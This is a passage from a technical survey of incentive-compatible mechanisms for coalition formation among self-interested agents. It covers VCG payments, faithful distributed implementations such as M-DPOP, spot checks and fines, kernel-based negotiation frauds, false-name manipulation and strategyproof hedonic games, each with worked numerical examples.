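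The mechanism is weakest in its second stage, because an agent's report of its own earnings affects only the others' transfers, so the agent gains nothing from honesty. If agents 2 and 3 have to fund agent 1's reward, they would both be better off agreeing to report less than they earned. The mechanism is therefore most convincing when everyone can see the earnings, for example because a customer pays for each delivery through a common account.

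Another difficulty is getting agents to take part. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, Kunimoto and Zhang (2020) give an example in which a generalised version of Mezzetti's mechanism is efficient and truthful but never ensures that both traders want to participate. They then look for conditions under which another two-stage mechanism does better.

### Reports about other agents' reliability

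*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) applies payment after the event to a problem very similar to agent 1's. A company wants to give a task to one of several contractors, each of which may fail. The contractors have worked with one another before, so the company asks each how reliable the others are. Any contractor that wants the job has a reason to understate its rivals' reliability.

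They start with an earlier mechanism by Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in which contractors report only their own reliability. In their example, the task is worth 300 to the company:

| Contractor | Cost | Probability of success | Expected gain for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 100 |

In an ordinary Vickrey auction, contractor 1 can win the job by claiming that it always succeeds. It receives 300 − 120 = 180 and spends 100 on the work, for a profit of 80. Under Porter's mechanism, contractor 1 receives the 180 only if it succeeds and must pay 120 if it fails. If it lied, it would receive 30 on average and still spend 100 on the work, for an average loss of 70.

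This no longer works when contractors report on each other. In another example, two contractors have no costs and the task is worth 1. The company averages their opinions, and if both are honest, the estimated probability of success is 0.7 for contractor 1 and 0.8 for contractor 2. If contractor 1 instead claims that contractor 2 always fails, contractor 1 gets the job and expects to make 0.1, whereas it would have made nothing by reporting honestly.

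Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by also paying the contractors that do not get the job. Everyone's payment depends on whether the chosen contractor succeeds, so each contractor's expected payoff equals the group's expected gain minus a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.6 in the example, contractor 1 expects 0.2 when contractor 2 does the work and 0.1 when contractor 1 does. To find an amount that a contractor cannot influence, the centre replaces that contractor's opinions with the ones that give the rest of the group the lowest expected gain without that contractor.

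Unlike Mezzetti's mechanism, this one needs only one round of reports, because the centre can see whether the task succeeded. However, it doesn't balance the budget, and it relies on the customer to report failures honestly. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that customers will do so because they don't want to bankrupt a contractor they may need again. This seems a rather weak safeguard when the sums are large.

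Their experiments measured computing time, not how often agents lie. With 20 companies requesting tasks and 15 contractors, finding the best allocation took at most 34 seconds for 5 tasks, 40 minutes for 8 and three days for 10. The mechanism has to solve several such problems to set the payments.

### When the search is only approximate

VCG payments make truthful reports worthwhile because the centre chooses the best outcome for the reports it receives. For 25 agents, an exact structure search should take a few minutes, so the centre has time to repeat it once for each agent to find the payments. With many more agents, it would have to use an approximate search, and the payments might then no longer make truthful reports worthwhile, even with private values.

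Suppose the centre examines {3},{1,2} first and then {1},{2,3}. It stops once it finds a structure worth at least two thirds of an upper bound, which is the sum of each agent's highest reported payoff. With honest reports, the bound is 3.5 + 5.5 + 4.5 = 13.5, so the search stops at {3},{1,2}, which is worth 9. If agent 3 claims that {2,3} would give it 5 instead of 4.5, the bound rises to 14 and 9 is no longer enough, so the search goes on to {1},{2,3}, whose true worth is 11. VCG payments make agent 3's payoff equal to the group's total minus a fixed amount, so the lie raises its payoff by 2.

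This particular lie helps everyone. Nisan and Ronen observe that, under VCG payments, an agent's only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better outcome. But agents that guess one another's reports can easily make the outcome worse. In their example, an auctioneer uses a faulty algorithm that gives the item to the second-highest bidder. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins. Alice therefore wants to bid less than Bob, Bob then wants to bid less than Alice, and even Carol may end up winning.

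The exception is an algorithm that is "maximal in range", meaning that it fixes a set of outcomes before it receives any reports and always finds the best outcome in that set. This is VCG with fewer outcomes, so the original proof applies. One example is Sandholm and colleagues' smallest search, which checks only the full group and every division into two coalitions. A search that stops when it runs out of time, or when a bound based on the reports is close enough, is not generally maximal in range.

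Nisan and Ronen proved that in auctions of several different items, essentially no other approximate algorithm is truthful with VCG payments. They also showed that unless such a truthful mechanism finds the exact optimum, it sometimes fails to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. Their proof doesn't cover coalition formation, but the restricted search above has a similar flaw. If the only valuable coalitions were {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, the search could never form all three.

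A well-chosen set of outcomes can bring the result close to the optimum. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, study auctions of many identical items in which each bidder lists a limited number of offers. They consider only allocations that let a few bidders receive any quantity they have asked for and sell the remaining items in equal-sized bundles. Searching these allocations comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes, in polynomial time for any fixed level of accuracy. If the centre can learn a bidder's valuation only by asking about one quantity at a time, a similar method guarantees half of the optimum, and they prove that no approximate mechanism with VCG payments can guarantee more without exponentially many questions. The literature on shared calculation contains no comparable choice of coalition structures.

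Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second-chance" mechanism that can use any algorithm. Along with its honest report, each agent may suggest changes to the algorithm's input. The centre runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the suggested ones, then keeps the result that is best according to the original reports. For example, agent 3 could truthfully report 4.5 and ask the centre to try 5 as well. The centre would then find {1},{2,3}, which is worth 11, and choose it. An agent that thinks of a useful lie can therefore have the centre test it instead of telling it. This makes honesty sensible for an agent that knows of no better strategy, which is a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy provides. The centre also has to run the algorithm again for every suggestion.

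## Can the agents run a truthful mechanism themselves?

VCG payments require a trusted centre that receives every report, searches for the best structure and calculates what each agent owes. If the agents share these jobs, each job gives them a new way to cheat. Suppose agent 3 calculates the value of {2,3}, as under DCG, and sends its report to agent 2 through agent 1. Agent 1 can change the reported value from 10 to 7. Agent 3 owes 1.5 under VCG, but if it calculates its own payment, it can enter 0. Any agent can also skip its calculations and send plausible guesses.

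A direct mechanism avoids these problems because the agents only report. However, *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) points out that it also prevents them from sharing the computation, even if there is a practical way to do so. Agents that want to share the work therefore need an indirect mechanism and some assurance that the others will follow its instructions.

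### What makes a mechanism faithful

*Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2004) begins with a network that must choose its most powerful computer for a heavy task. Each computer is supposed to report its power truthfully and help identify the winner. But the winner's owner loses computing time, so owners have a reason to alter the program. Shneidman and Parkes call this "rational manipulation" and treat it as a distinct type of system failure. Unlike a random fault, it is predictable, because an agent deviates only if it expects to gain.

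The designer gives each agent a suggested strategy $s_i$, which is the program it should run. Let $g$ be the rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome. The mechanism is faithful if the suggested strategies form an ex post Nash equilibrium. For every agent $i$, every alternative program $s_i'$ and all types $t$,

$$u_i\big(g(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i})), t_i\big) \ge u_i\big(g(s_i'(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i})), t_i\big).$$

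This is the ex post requirement, extended from an agent's report to everything it does. Dominant strategies are too strong a requirement here because the agents carry out the rules themselves. If the others miscalculate the payments, honesty may no longer be an agent's best choice. Shneidman and Parkes also assume that an indifferent agent will follow the program.

An agent running the program takes three kinds of action: it reveals information about its type, passes on other agents' messages, and computes. Lying about its type gives an agent no more power than it would have if a trusted centre ran the mechanism. Computing is more dangerous, because an agent that miscalculates can bring about outcomes that no lie about its type could.

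Whether other agents can check a reported coalition value depends on who knows the inputs. If only agent 1 knows the inputs to the value of {2,3}, its report reveals private information, and nobody can check it by repeating the work. If the inputs are public, as Riley assumes, the report is the result of a computation that any other agent can repeat, which gives the designer a remedy besides payments.

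To prove that a mechanism is faithful, Shneidman and Parkes check three conditions. First, truthful reporting must be a dominant strategy in the version with a centre. Second, each agent must do best by passing messages correctly, whatever else it does. Third, the same must hold for computing correctly. The designer can check the last two conditions one phase at a time if someone certifies the result of each phase before the next begins. Shneidman and Parkes also draw on three design principles from a companion paper: dividing the work so that agents have no stake in what they compute, having several agents do the same work, and asking agents only for computations that reveal their own information.

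### Keeping agents away from their own payments

Petcu, Faltings and Parkes (2008), in *M-DPOP*, apply the partition principle to VCG. It has three requirements:

1. If everyone follows the program, the agents find the best outcome, both with and without each agent's preferences, and the bank receives the correct payments.
2. No agent can influence the solution that ignores its own preferences, or what the others then report about the harm it causes them.
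3. The chosen outcome takes effect and the bank collects the money.

In the running example, agents 1 and 2 work out agent 3's payment without its help. The best structure for the two of them is {3},{1,2}. Agent 1 would earn 3.5 there instead of 1, so it reports a loss of 2.5 from agent 3's presence. Agent 2 would earn 4.5 instead of 5.5, so it reports a gain of 1. The bank subtracts the gain from the loss and charges agent 3 the correct 1.5. Agents 1 and 2 each need to know only their own payoffs in the two structures.

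M-DPOP lets agents run a truthful mechanism themselves for decisions such as meeting times and airport slots. It extends DPOP, an algorithm for cooperative agents. DPOP arranges the decisions in a tree, with decisions that directly affect one another on the same branch. Starting from the leaves, each agent sends its parent a table with the best total its branch can achieve for every relevant combination of decisions higher up. The agent at the top then chooses, and the choices pass back down.

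The simplest way to set VCG payments for $n$ agents is to run DPOP $n+1$ times, once with everyone and once with each agent left out in turn. M-DPOP saves work by reusing tables from the first run, but only those that the excluded agent could not have influenced. When agent $i$ drops out, the others reconnect the tree around it and ignore its messages. If an agent at the end of a branch has not changed position, it sends its parent an empty message as a signal to reuse the old table. Agents recalculate the tables that depended on agent $i$. Petcu and colleagues proved that the whole procedure is faithful.

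M-DPOP was tested on simulated meeting schedules with 10 to 100 agents, each attending one to five meetings. With 100 agents, it needed almost ten times fewer messages than the simple version, and it reused up to 87% of the effort for setting payments. In auctions of 50 goods where every agent wanted a bundle of three, reuse fell from close to 100% with 5 agents to about 20% with 40, because more of the bids overlapped.

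The bank keeps the VCG payments, which came to as much as 35% of the total utility in the meeting problems. As with any VCG mechanism, the agents cannot simply divide this money among themselves. *BB-M-DPOP* explores ways to use the structure of the problem to bring the budget closer to balance.

M-DPOP still needs a trusted bank, a secure channel from each agent to the bank, and a way to stop one agent from posing as several. It also assumes that agents are "rational but helpful", meaning they do not hurt others when they gain nothing from it. This assumption is questionable among rivals. If agent 1 reports its loss from agent 3's presence as 5 instead of 2.5, agent 3 has to pay 4 and keeps only 0.5. Agent 3 would do better to stay out, and agent 1 could then form the coalition {1,2}.

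The main difficulty in applying M-DPOP to shared calculation is that its agents already know their own payoffs. Under the 2005 version of DCVC, agent 3 calculates the value of {1,2}, which determines its own payment. If it reports 5 instead of 8, {1},{2,3} still forms, but {3},{1,2} no longer looks better for agents 1 and 2, so agent 3's payment falls from 1.5 to 0.

Reassigning the coalitions does not solve this, because any coalition's value can affect any agent's payment. A coalition without agent 3 may be the others' best alternative, and one that includes agent 3 determines what its partners earn. Partitioning cannot protect the coalition values, but once the agents have agreed on those values, it can protect the structure search and the payments.

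DPOP is also not well suited to a search in which any group may form. Its largest message grows exponentially with the number of closely connected decisions, and here every agent's decision is connected to every other's. M-DPOP would work better for delivery companies that can team up only with their neighbours.

### Comparing several copies of the same work

Shneidman and Parkes's *Using Redundancy to Improve Robustness of Distributed Mechanism Implementations* considers redundancy in both computation and communication. Their 2004 paper applies redundancy to internet routing, where separately owned networks carry one another's traffic. In one example, the cheapest route from X to Z runs through D and C, which each have a cost of 1, while the route through A costs 5. If C claims a cost of 5, this traffic moves to A, but C may still gain from higher payments for other traffic.

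Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues designed VCG payments that make the networks report their costs truthfully, but relied on the networks to calculate the routes and payments correctly. Shneidman and Parkes add checkers: every neighbour of a network repeats that network's calculations, using copies of the messages it receives. If the network alters a message before copying it to its neighbours, the neighbour that sent the message still has the original. A bank compares short fingerprints of everyone's tables and restarts the phase if any differ.

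The restart deters cheating because the networks all want the system to start working. Once traffic is flowing, the bank instead imposes fines slightly larger than the gain from cheating.

A restart would not deter agent 1. It earns 1 both in the best structure and while nobody cooperates, so it loses nothing if the agents have to repeatedly recalculate {2,3}. Agents 2 and 3 each lose 3.5 in every round of delay. The agents therefore need to find out who is lying, which SICVC's double calculation does not reveal.

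Plans already rule out overstatements, and in many cases they can also expose understatements. If agent 1 reports 7 for {2,3} and another agent produces a plan that earns 10, that plan proves that 7 is too low, and nobody has to decide whom to trust. But agent 1 may have been honest and failed to find the better plan. To avoid fining honest agents, the group could require everyone to use the same program with the same settings, so that two honest calculations always match.

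Shneidman and Parkes assume that agents do not collude and that nothing else goes wrong, though a crashed computer could look like a cheat. They also leave open how the agents themselves could replace the bank. Petcu and colleagues point to work by Izmalkov and colleagues (2005) that uses cryptographic tools, comparable to physical ballot boxes, to run any centralised mechanism without a trusted centre. However, this method needs a direct connection between every pair of agents, and it was meant to show what is possible in theory rather than to keep the computing manageable.

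### Spot checks and fines

Repeating every calculation doubles the work, so the agents could repeat only a random few. Sandholm and colleagues proposed this for a shared search for the best coalition structure, in which everyone already knows the coalition values. Each agent searches its part of the structures and announces the best one it found. One randomly chosen agent then repeats another agent's search. If it finds a better structure than the one announced, the other agent pays it a fine $P$.

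The scheme has no equilibrium in which both agents behave predictably. If the first agent always searches, the checker has no fine to collect, so it won't check. But if the checker never checks, the first agent can skip the search. In a simplified version, searching costs each agent $c$, the fine is $P$, and a check always exposes an agent that skipped. The first agent is indifferent between searching and skipping when the probability of a check is $c/P$. The checker is indifferent between checking and not checking when the probability of skipping is also $c/P$. With a cost of 1 and a fine of 20, both probabilities are 5%. A larger fine makes both skipping and checking rarer.

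In the full version, an agent can also learn from its early results whether the rest of the search is likely to be worthwhile. Sandholm and colleagues left the equilibrium of this version to later work. They also note that if the fine were much larger than the values of the structures, an agent would have little temptation to announce a structure merely because it suits that agent.

The same idea can protect coalition values if the checker repeats the calculation itself. Suppose a lie gains $g$, and the agents catch and undo it with probability $q$. The liar keeps the gain with probability $1-q$ and pays the fine with probability $q$, so lying does not pay if

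$$P \ge \frac{(1-q)g}{q}.$$

Agent 1 gains 2.5 by understating the value of {2,3}. If the agents check one report in ten, the fine must be at least 22.5 to make the lie unprofitable, which is about twice the 11 that the best structure earns. If they discover the lie too late to undo it, the fine must be at least 25.

Calculation costs raise the fine further. Suppose agent 1 can save a cost $c$ by reporting 7 without doing the work, and this guess is wrong with probability $w$. The guess gains it $g$ only when it is wrong and nobody checks, so the condition becomes

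$$P \ge \frac{(1-q)g + c/w}{q}.$$

The following fines are the minimum when $g$ is 2.5 and $w$ is 0.5:

| Probability of a check | Calculation is free | Calculation costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 2.17 |

Agent 1 may be unable to pay such fines. Once the agents undo its lie, it works alone and earns 1. If that is all it can pay, the agents have to check at least 71% of its reports even when calculation is free. If the calculation costs 0.5, they have to check every report, so there is no point in asking agent 1 to calculate the value. A deposit would help, but an agent with little money might be unable to provide one.

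Spot checks are much better at catching an agent that guesses many values to avoid calculating them than one that lies about a single value. With 25 agents, checking a tenth of the values takes about 3.4 million extra calculations, compared with 33.6 million for checking them all. An agent that guesses wrongly on 50 values then has only a 0.5% chance of escaping every check, while an agent that tells a single well-chosen lie has a 90% chance.

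To check for overstatement, the agents need to recalculate only the coalitions in the structure that the search selects, of which there are at most 25, because an overstated coalition can change the structure only if it is selected. Checks for understatement can't be this selective, because an understated coalition could be any of the millions that the search rejected.

The checker may also collude with the liar. If agent 2 is the checker, agent 1's lie costs agent 2 only 1. Agent 1 gains 2.5 from the lie, so it can offer agent 2 a bribe of 2 to confirm the 7, and both gain. If they keep to the agreement, nobody pays the fine, however large it is. But if the fine goes to the checker, agent 2 can break the agreement and collect 22.5. Agent 3 loses too much from the lie to accept such a bribe, so choosing the checker at random after the agents report would make bribery harder.

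### Paying someone else to calculate

People who pay for outsourced computation face a simpler version of this problem. The worker usually does not care what the answer is, so $g$ is zero and the only temptation is to save effort. The minimum fine is then $c/(wq)$. With a cost of 0.5 and one check in ten, the minimum fine is 10 if a guess is wrong half the time, but 500 if a guess is wrong only once in a hundred times. When answers are easy to guess, the buyer needs very large fines or frequent checks, although skipping the work also does less harm. Shneidman and Parkes mention users of distributed computing projects who had no stake in the answers but cheated to inflate the credit for their contributions.

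In a rational proof, the client rewards accuracy without repeating the whole calculation. It pays the worker by a formula whose average is highest when the answer is right. Suppose the value of {2,3} is its average earnings over 1,000 possible days of orders. Agent 1 reports an average of $r$. The centre then calculates the earnings $b$ for one randomly chosen day and deducts $k(r-b)^2$ from a fixed reward. If the true average is $x$, the expected deduction is

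$$k(r-x)^2 + k\,\mathrm{Var}(b),$$

where the second term measures how much earnings vary from day to day. Agent 1 cannot affect that term, so apart from its interest in the coalition structure, it does best to report $x$.

Agent 1 does have such an interest, and an understatement of $d$ still benefits it if $kd^2$ is less than $g$. But to keep {2,3} from forming, $d$ has to exceed the gap between the best structure with {2,3} and the best one without it. The group's loss from a lie that benefits agent 1 therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt{g/k}$. If $g$ is 2.5, the limit is 2 when $k$ is 0.625 and 0.5 when $k$ is 10. This limit holds even if the centre does not detect the lie or know the true value.

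But a large $k$ also exposes honest agents to big deductions. If {2,3} earns 16 on the chosen day and the average is 10, agent 1 loses 22.5 from its reward when $k$ is 0.625 and 360 when $k$ is 10. The method also requires the value to be an average. If the value comes from the best of many possible routes, calculating one random route is almost no help in checking whether agent 1 has found the best.

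### Truthful distributed optimisation

*A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) also drops the assumption that agents are helpful. Its agents want low costs for themselves but will harm others when doing so doesn't raise their own costs. Together they look for the decision with the lowest total cost. As in the simple version of M-DPOP, they solve the problem once with everyone and then once more for each agent, leaving that agent out. A central unit takes the median of their answers, asks the agents what each outcome would cost them, and sets VCG payments.

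A malicious agent can break this first version by using its true costs in the main problem and false ones in the problems that determine the others' payments. It can raise those payments until everyone else leaves and it alone determines the outcome. To prevent this, Zhong and Angeli's second version checks whether each agent's data from all the problems could have come from a single convex, or bowl-shaped, cost function. An agent that fails this check pays a penalty.

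With enough steps, the mechanism provably keeps any agent from gaining more than a chosen small amount by misreporting, and brings the total cost equally close to the minimum. In a simulation of four electric vehicles coordinating their charging over 24 hours, each did best by using its true preferences. When one tried to raise the others' payments, its own payoff fell faster than theirs.

Most of the assumptions behind these results do not carry over to coalition values:

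| Assumption | Does it hold for coalition values? |
|---|---|
| Costs are strongly convex, so there is one best decision | No. The agents choose between separate structures, and two can tie |
| Each agent's private information concerns its own costs | No. Agent 1 reports what agents 2 and 3 could earn |
| Agents choose their lies before the process starts | Yes, if they all report at once, but not if they see one another's reports first |
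| A central unit selects the outcome and sets the payments | Only if the agents accept a trusted organiser |
| Agents avoid lies that could trigger the penalty | Yes, but this does not rule out a consistent lie |

The group can easily adapt the consistency test by having each agent submit its coalition values once and using the same copy in every search, both for choosing the structure and for setting payments. This would stop an agent from reporting one value to influence the structure and another to raise a rival's bill. But agent 1 could still report 7 for {2,3}, because it can use the same false figure throughout.

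## How well have coalition formation protocols resisted lying?

Most protocols that offer some protection against lying ask each agent only for information about itself, such as its tasks, the cost of its work or its preferred partners. The coalition values follow from these answers, so agent 1 cannot simply announce that {2,3} is worth 7. But it can still lie about itself, and in some protocols it can harm a rival coalition indirectly.

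### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

Some of the earliest results concern "task oriented domains". Each agent starts with a set of tasks, and a cost function assigns a cost to any set of tasks. A standard example is postmen who can shorten their rounds by exchanging letters. A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately.

For such domains, *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) presents a mechanism that uses cryptographic techniques and leaves no agent worse off than it would be alone. If the domain is also concave, no group can gain by leaving. In a concave domain, adding a task to a set of tasks raises the cost by no more than adding it to a subset would.

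*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* (Yagodnick and Rosenschein, 1998) works out which lies about tasks would benefit the agent telling them. In its main mechanism, all the agents form one coalition and a lottery picks one agent to do every task. The lottery's probabilities make each agent's expected cost equal its Shapley share of the total. An agent can lie by hiding a task, inventing one that does not exist (a phantom), or inventing one that it can produce on demand (a decoy). For example, a postman could create a decoy by writing a letter to a suitable address.

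| Domain | Hiding a task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Never pays | A large enough penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Concave | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

A phantom task is risky because the lottery may pick another agent, which will then find nothing to deliver. A decoy task avoids this risk because it comes with something to deliver. Suppose agent 1's own round costs 8, agent 2's costs 4 and a joint round costs 9. The Shapley shares are 6.5 and 2.5, so the lottery picks agent 1 with probability 6.5/9, or 72%. Agent 1 then adds a decoy letter to an address that it passes on its own round. Its solo cost stays at 8, but the joint round needs a detour that raises its cost to 12. The shares become 8 and 4, and agent 1's probability falls to 67%. If the lottery picks agent 1, it can skip the decoy letter and complete the joint round at the original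 cost of 9, so its expected cost is 6 instead of 6.5. Agent 2's expected cost rises from 2.5 to 4.

This domain is not concave, because the extra letter adds nothing to agent 1's own round but adds 3 to the larger joint round. With two agents, the one with the longer round can always construct a decoy that may help it and cannot hurt it, without knowing the other's tasks. Yagodnick and Rosenschein found no such method for larger groups, where a decoy sometimes helps the liar and sometimes harms it.

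Honesty also depends on how the agents divide the work. If they instead bargain over who does which tasks and choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, all three kinds of lie can benefit the liar, even in concave domains. The lottery mechanism always forms the full group, so its guarantees cover only how costs are shared, not lies that change which coalitions form.

### A fraud in kernel-based negotiation

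Agents that can form several coalitions may bargain by threatening to join a different one. The kernel is a payoff rule that balances these threats. An agent's threat against a partner is the most that it and some other agents could gain, over what they earn now, by forming a coalition without that partner. Two partners are in balance when their threats are equal, or when the one with the weaker threat already receives no more than its solo value.

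*On Safe Kernel Stable Coalition Forming among Agents* (Blankenburg and Klusch, 2004) examined KCA, a negotiation protocol that uses this rule. Each agent announces how much it would contribute to every coalition it could join, and a coalition's value is the sum of its members' contributions. Coalition leaders then propose mergers, and the agents carry out at most one merger per round.

A dishonest agent can wait until it has everyone else's figures before sending its own. It alone then knows the whole game, so it can simulate the negotiation and see which coalition it will join. It then exaggerates its contribution to a different coalition, one that will not form, to strengthen its threat.

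In Blankenburg and Klusch's example, each of three agents is worth nothing alone. The coalition {1,2} is worth 5, {1,3} is worth 1, {2,3} is worth 2, and all three together are worth nothing.

| Value of {1,3} after agent 1's report | Coalition that forms | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | {1,2} | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | {1,2} | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | {1,3} | 4.5, less the missing 5 | 0 |

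With honest reports, agent 1's threat is 1 − 2 = −1 and agent 2's is 2 − 3 = −1. If agent 1 exaggerates the value of {1,3} by 3, half of that amount moves from agent 2 to agent 1. Nobody can detect the lie, because only agent 1 knows what it could contribute and {1,3} never forms. But if agent 1 exaggerates by 5, {1,3} does form, and agent 1 must then supply the missing 5 and ends up with a loss of 0.5.

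The obligation to make up a shortfall would also stop agent 1 from lying in the running example if the agents chose the structure with the highest reported total. To get into {1,2}, agent 1 would have to overstate its contribution by more than 2. The kernel would give it just over 3, but after making up the shortfall it would keep slightly less than the 1 it earns alone. Agent 3 could still gain by lying. The kernel gives it 4 in {2,3}, but if it exaggerates its contribution to {1,3} by 1.5, it gets 4.75 without ever having to deliver the exaggerated contribution.

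Blankenburg and Klusch conclude that the fraud is possible in principle but impractical, because the liar has to simulate a negotiation for each of an exponential number of alternative coalitions. This seems a weak defence, because a liar needs the exponential search only to find the best lie and could settle for the first profitable one. In a group of three, there are also few coalitions to search. The delay in sending its figures may be a bigger problem for the liar, since it could make the others suspicious.

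The kernel lets an agent hide what it earns alone without changing its final earnings. The agent subtracts its solo value from every contribution it reports, which leaves the balance of threats the same. Other agents may still infer something about the hidden value. In an example with car dealers, one dealer claims a solo value of zero and offers to sell a partner's car to a customer for €2,000, but reports a contribution of only €500. The partner can infer that the dealer could have earned at least €1,500 by itself.

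### Encryption, payments in sequence and trust

Blankenburg, Dash and colleagues (2005), in *Trusted Kernel-Based Coalition Formation*, set out to remove the advantage of reporting last. Their agents report the tasks they want done, what each task is worth to them, what it would cost them to do tasks for others, and how reliable they have found the other agents. The exchange has three steps:

1. Each agent encrypts its report with its own key and sends it to all the others.
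2. Once an agent has everyone's encrypted report, it sends the others a confirmation.
3. Once an agent has everyone's confirmation, it releases its key.

No agent can read any report until all the reports are final. With 25 agents, each step takes 600 messages. Every agent then calculates the best task allocation for each coalition, the best coalition structure and the kernel payoffs. At each stage, the group adopts the most common answer.

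Agents make the payments in a fixed sequence before any work starts. Suppose agent A should receive 3, agent B should pay 1 and agent C should pay 2. C first gives B a locked digital payment of 2, which B can inspect but not spend. B then pays 3 to A. When A confirms the payment, C releases the key, so B has paid a net 1. If B sends A too little, A reports it and C withholds the key, so B loses the money it has already paid. In longer chains, an agent that underpays gets a correspondingly smaller payment from the next agent, minus a penalty. Blankenburg and colleagues prove that rational agents will follow this scheme, which needs no outside enforcer. One step of the proof relies on agents dealing with each other repeatedly, because an agent that has received its money gains nothing more in that round by reporting honestly on the payer.

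Their guarantee for the reports themselves is weaker. They call the mechanism "near incentive compatible", meaning that an agent may be able to profit by lying but cannot work out how. An agent that overstates the value of a task changes several coalition values at once. Since it has not seen the other reports, it cannot tell whether the resulting shift in threats will outweigh the extra amount it must contribute.

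This argument assumes that agents know nothing about one another beforehand. In a Bayesian game, an agent needs only probabilities to find a lie that benefits it on average, and agents that form coalitions repeatedly will learn much about their partners' costs. The encryption also does not prevent lies that do not depend on other reports, such as agent 1's report of 0 for {2,3} under DCVC.

Agent 1 can also undermine {2,3} by lying about reliability. Suppose agent 3's work for agent 2 accounts for 6 of the 10 that {2,3} earns, and agent 3 never fails. Agent 2 estimates agent 3's reliability by averaging its own opinion with agent 1's. If agent 1 claims that agent 3 always fails, the estimated probability of success drops to 0.5 and the expected value of {2,3} to 7. The structure {3},{1,2} then looks best, and the kernel gives agent 1 at least 1.5 instead of 1. Blankenburg and colleagues consider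 false reliability reports, but they again argue that the liar cannot know whether it will gain. Ramchurn and colleagues later offered a stronger remedy for such lies by making every agent's payment depend on whether the work succeeds.

The simulations tested whether agents learn who is reliable. Six agents played 200 games in coalitions of up to three, with new tasks and costs each time. They settled on the best coalition structures after about 167 games, and their payoffs approached the correct values by the end. No agents lied strategically, so the results do not measure how well the protocol resists deception.

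### False names and hidden skills

The group's majority rule assumes that each agent has one vote. On an open network, agent 1 might register under three names and outvote agents 2 and 3. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005), in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, showed that false names can also distort the payoffs. Suppose a job worth 12 requires a truck, a driver and a warehouse. Agent 1 has the truck, and agent 2 has the driver and the warehouse. The Shapley value gives them 6 each. If agent 2 registers the driver and the warehouse under separate names, each of the three names receives 4, so agent 2 collects 8.

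Yokoo and colleagues also considered agents that hide skills and groups that pose as a single agent. They proposed an "anonymity-proof core", which bases payoffs on skills rather than names and resists all three tricks. This core can be empty, but a relaxed version always exists. In hedonic games, agents care only about who their partners are. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Flammini, Monaco and Zhang, 2017) credits Vallée and colleagues with identifying when rational agents in these games can gain from false names. Vallée and colleagues do not provide a mechanism to stop them.

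### When agents can manipulate the core

Demange (2006), in *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games*, studied whether agents can gain by lying when the outcome must lie in the core. In this setting, only certain coalitions can form. Each agent reports how much it values belonging to each coalition it could join, and a coalition's value is the sum of these amounts across its members.

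The running example has an empty core, so suppose instead that agents 1 and 3 can work only with agent 2, one at a time. The possible coalitions are then {1,2}, {2,3} and the single agents, and a core outcome exists whatever their values. Here agents 2 and 3 form a coalition and split 10, while agent 1 earns 1 alone. Agent 2 must receive at least 7, since it could otherwise do better with agent 1, and at most 9, since agent 3 can earn 1 alone.

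The best core payoffs for agents 2 and 3 are therefore 9 and 3. These are also their incremental values, the amounts by which the best total would fall without them. Without agent 2 the total would drop from 11 to 2, and without agent 3 it would drop to 8. VCG payments leave each agent with its incremental value. Demange proved that if the possible coalitions guarantee a core outcome for all values, every agent receives its incremental value in some core outcome. Lying therefore cannot get an agent an outcome that it prefers to every outcome in the true core.

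But a protocol has to select a single outcome, and it can't give both agents their best core payoffs, because 9 and 3 add up to more than 10. Demange showed that any agent that receives less than its best core payoff can gain by exaggerating what it earns alone. Suppose the protocol always picks the core outcome that is worst for agent 2, which pays it 7. If agent 2 claims a solo value of 8.5, the protocol has to pay it at least 8.5. A claim above 9 would backfire, because agent 2 would end up alone with its real solo value of 2.

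The same protocol is truthful for agents 1 and 3, which always receive their incremental values. In effect, they bid in a second-price auction to partner with agent 2. Demange found an exact test for whether core outcomes can be selected so that honesty is a dominant strategy for two given agents. Two agents fail the test if certain chains of coalitions connect them. The simplest chain is a single coalition containing both agents. The next simplest has two separate coalitions, each containing one of the agents, and a third that overlaps both coalitions but contains neither agent.

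As with VCG, agents can still gain by colluding. If agent 1 understates what {1,2} is worth to it, so that the pair appears to be worth 3 instead of 8, agent 2 loses its alternative and its payoff falls from 7 to 2. Agent 3 then receives 8 instead of 3 and can share the extra 5 with agent 1.

Demange's results also depend on agents reporting only their own payoffs. If agent 1 falsely reported the value of {2,3} as 0, this protocol would form {1,2} and pay agent 1 its apparent incremental value of 6, instead of the 1 it would get by reporting honestly.

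### Choosing partners without payments

When agents cannot pay one another, for legal, ethical or practical reasons, a mechanism can make honesty worthwhile only through the coalitions it chooses. Flammini, Monaco and Zhang study hedonic games in which each agent gives every other agent a score. In additively separable games, an agent's payoff is the sum of its scores for its partners. In fractional games, that sum is divided by the size of the coalition.

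The difficulty arises even with two agents. Suppose agent 1 gives agent 2 a score of 0.5, while agent 2 gives agent 1 a score of −0.1. Their total payoff is 0.4 together and 0 apart, so a mechanism that guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimum has to pair them. But agent 2 would rather be alone, and it can force the mechanism to separate them by reporting −1, which makes the pair's total appear negative.

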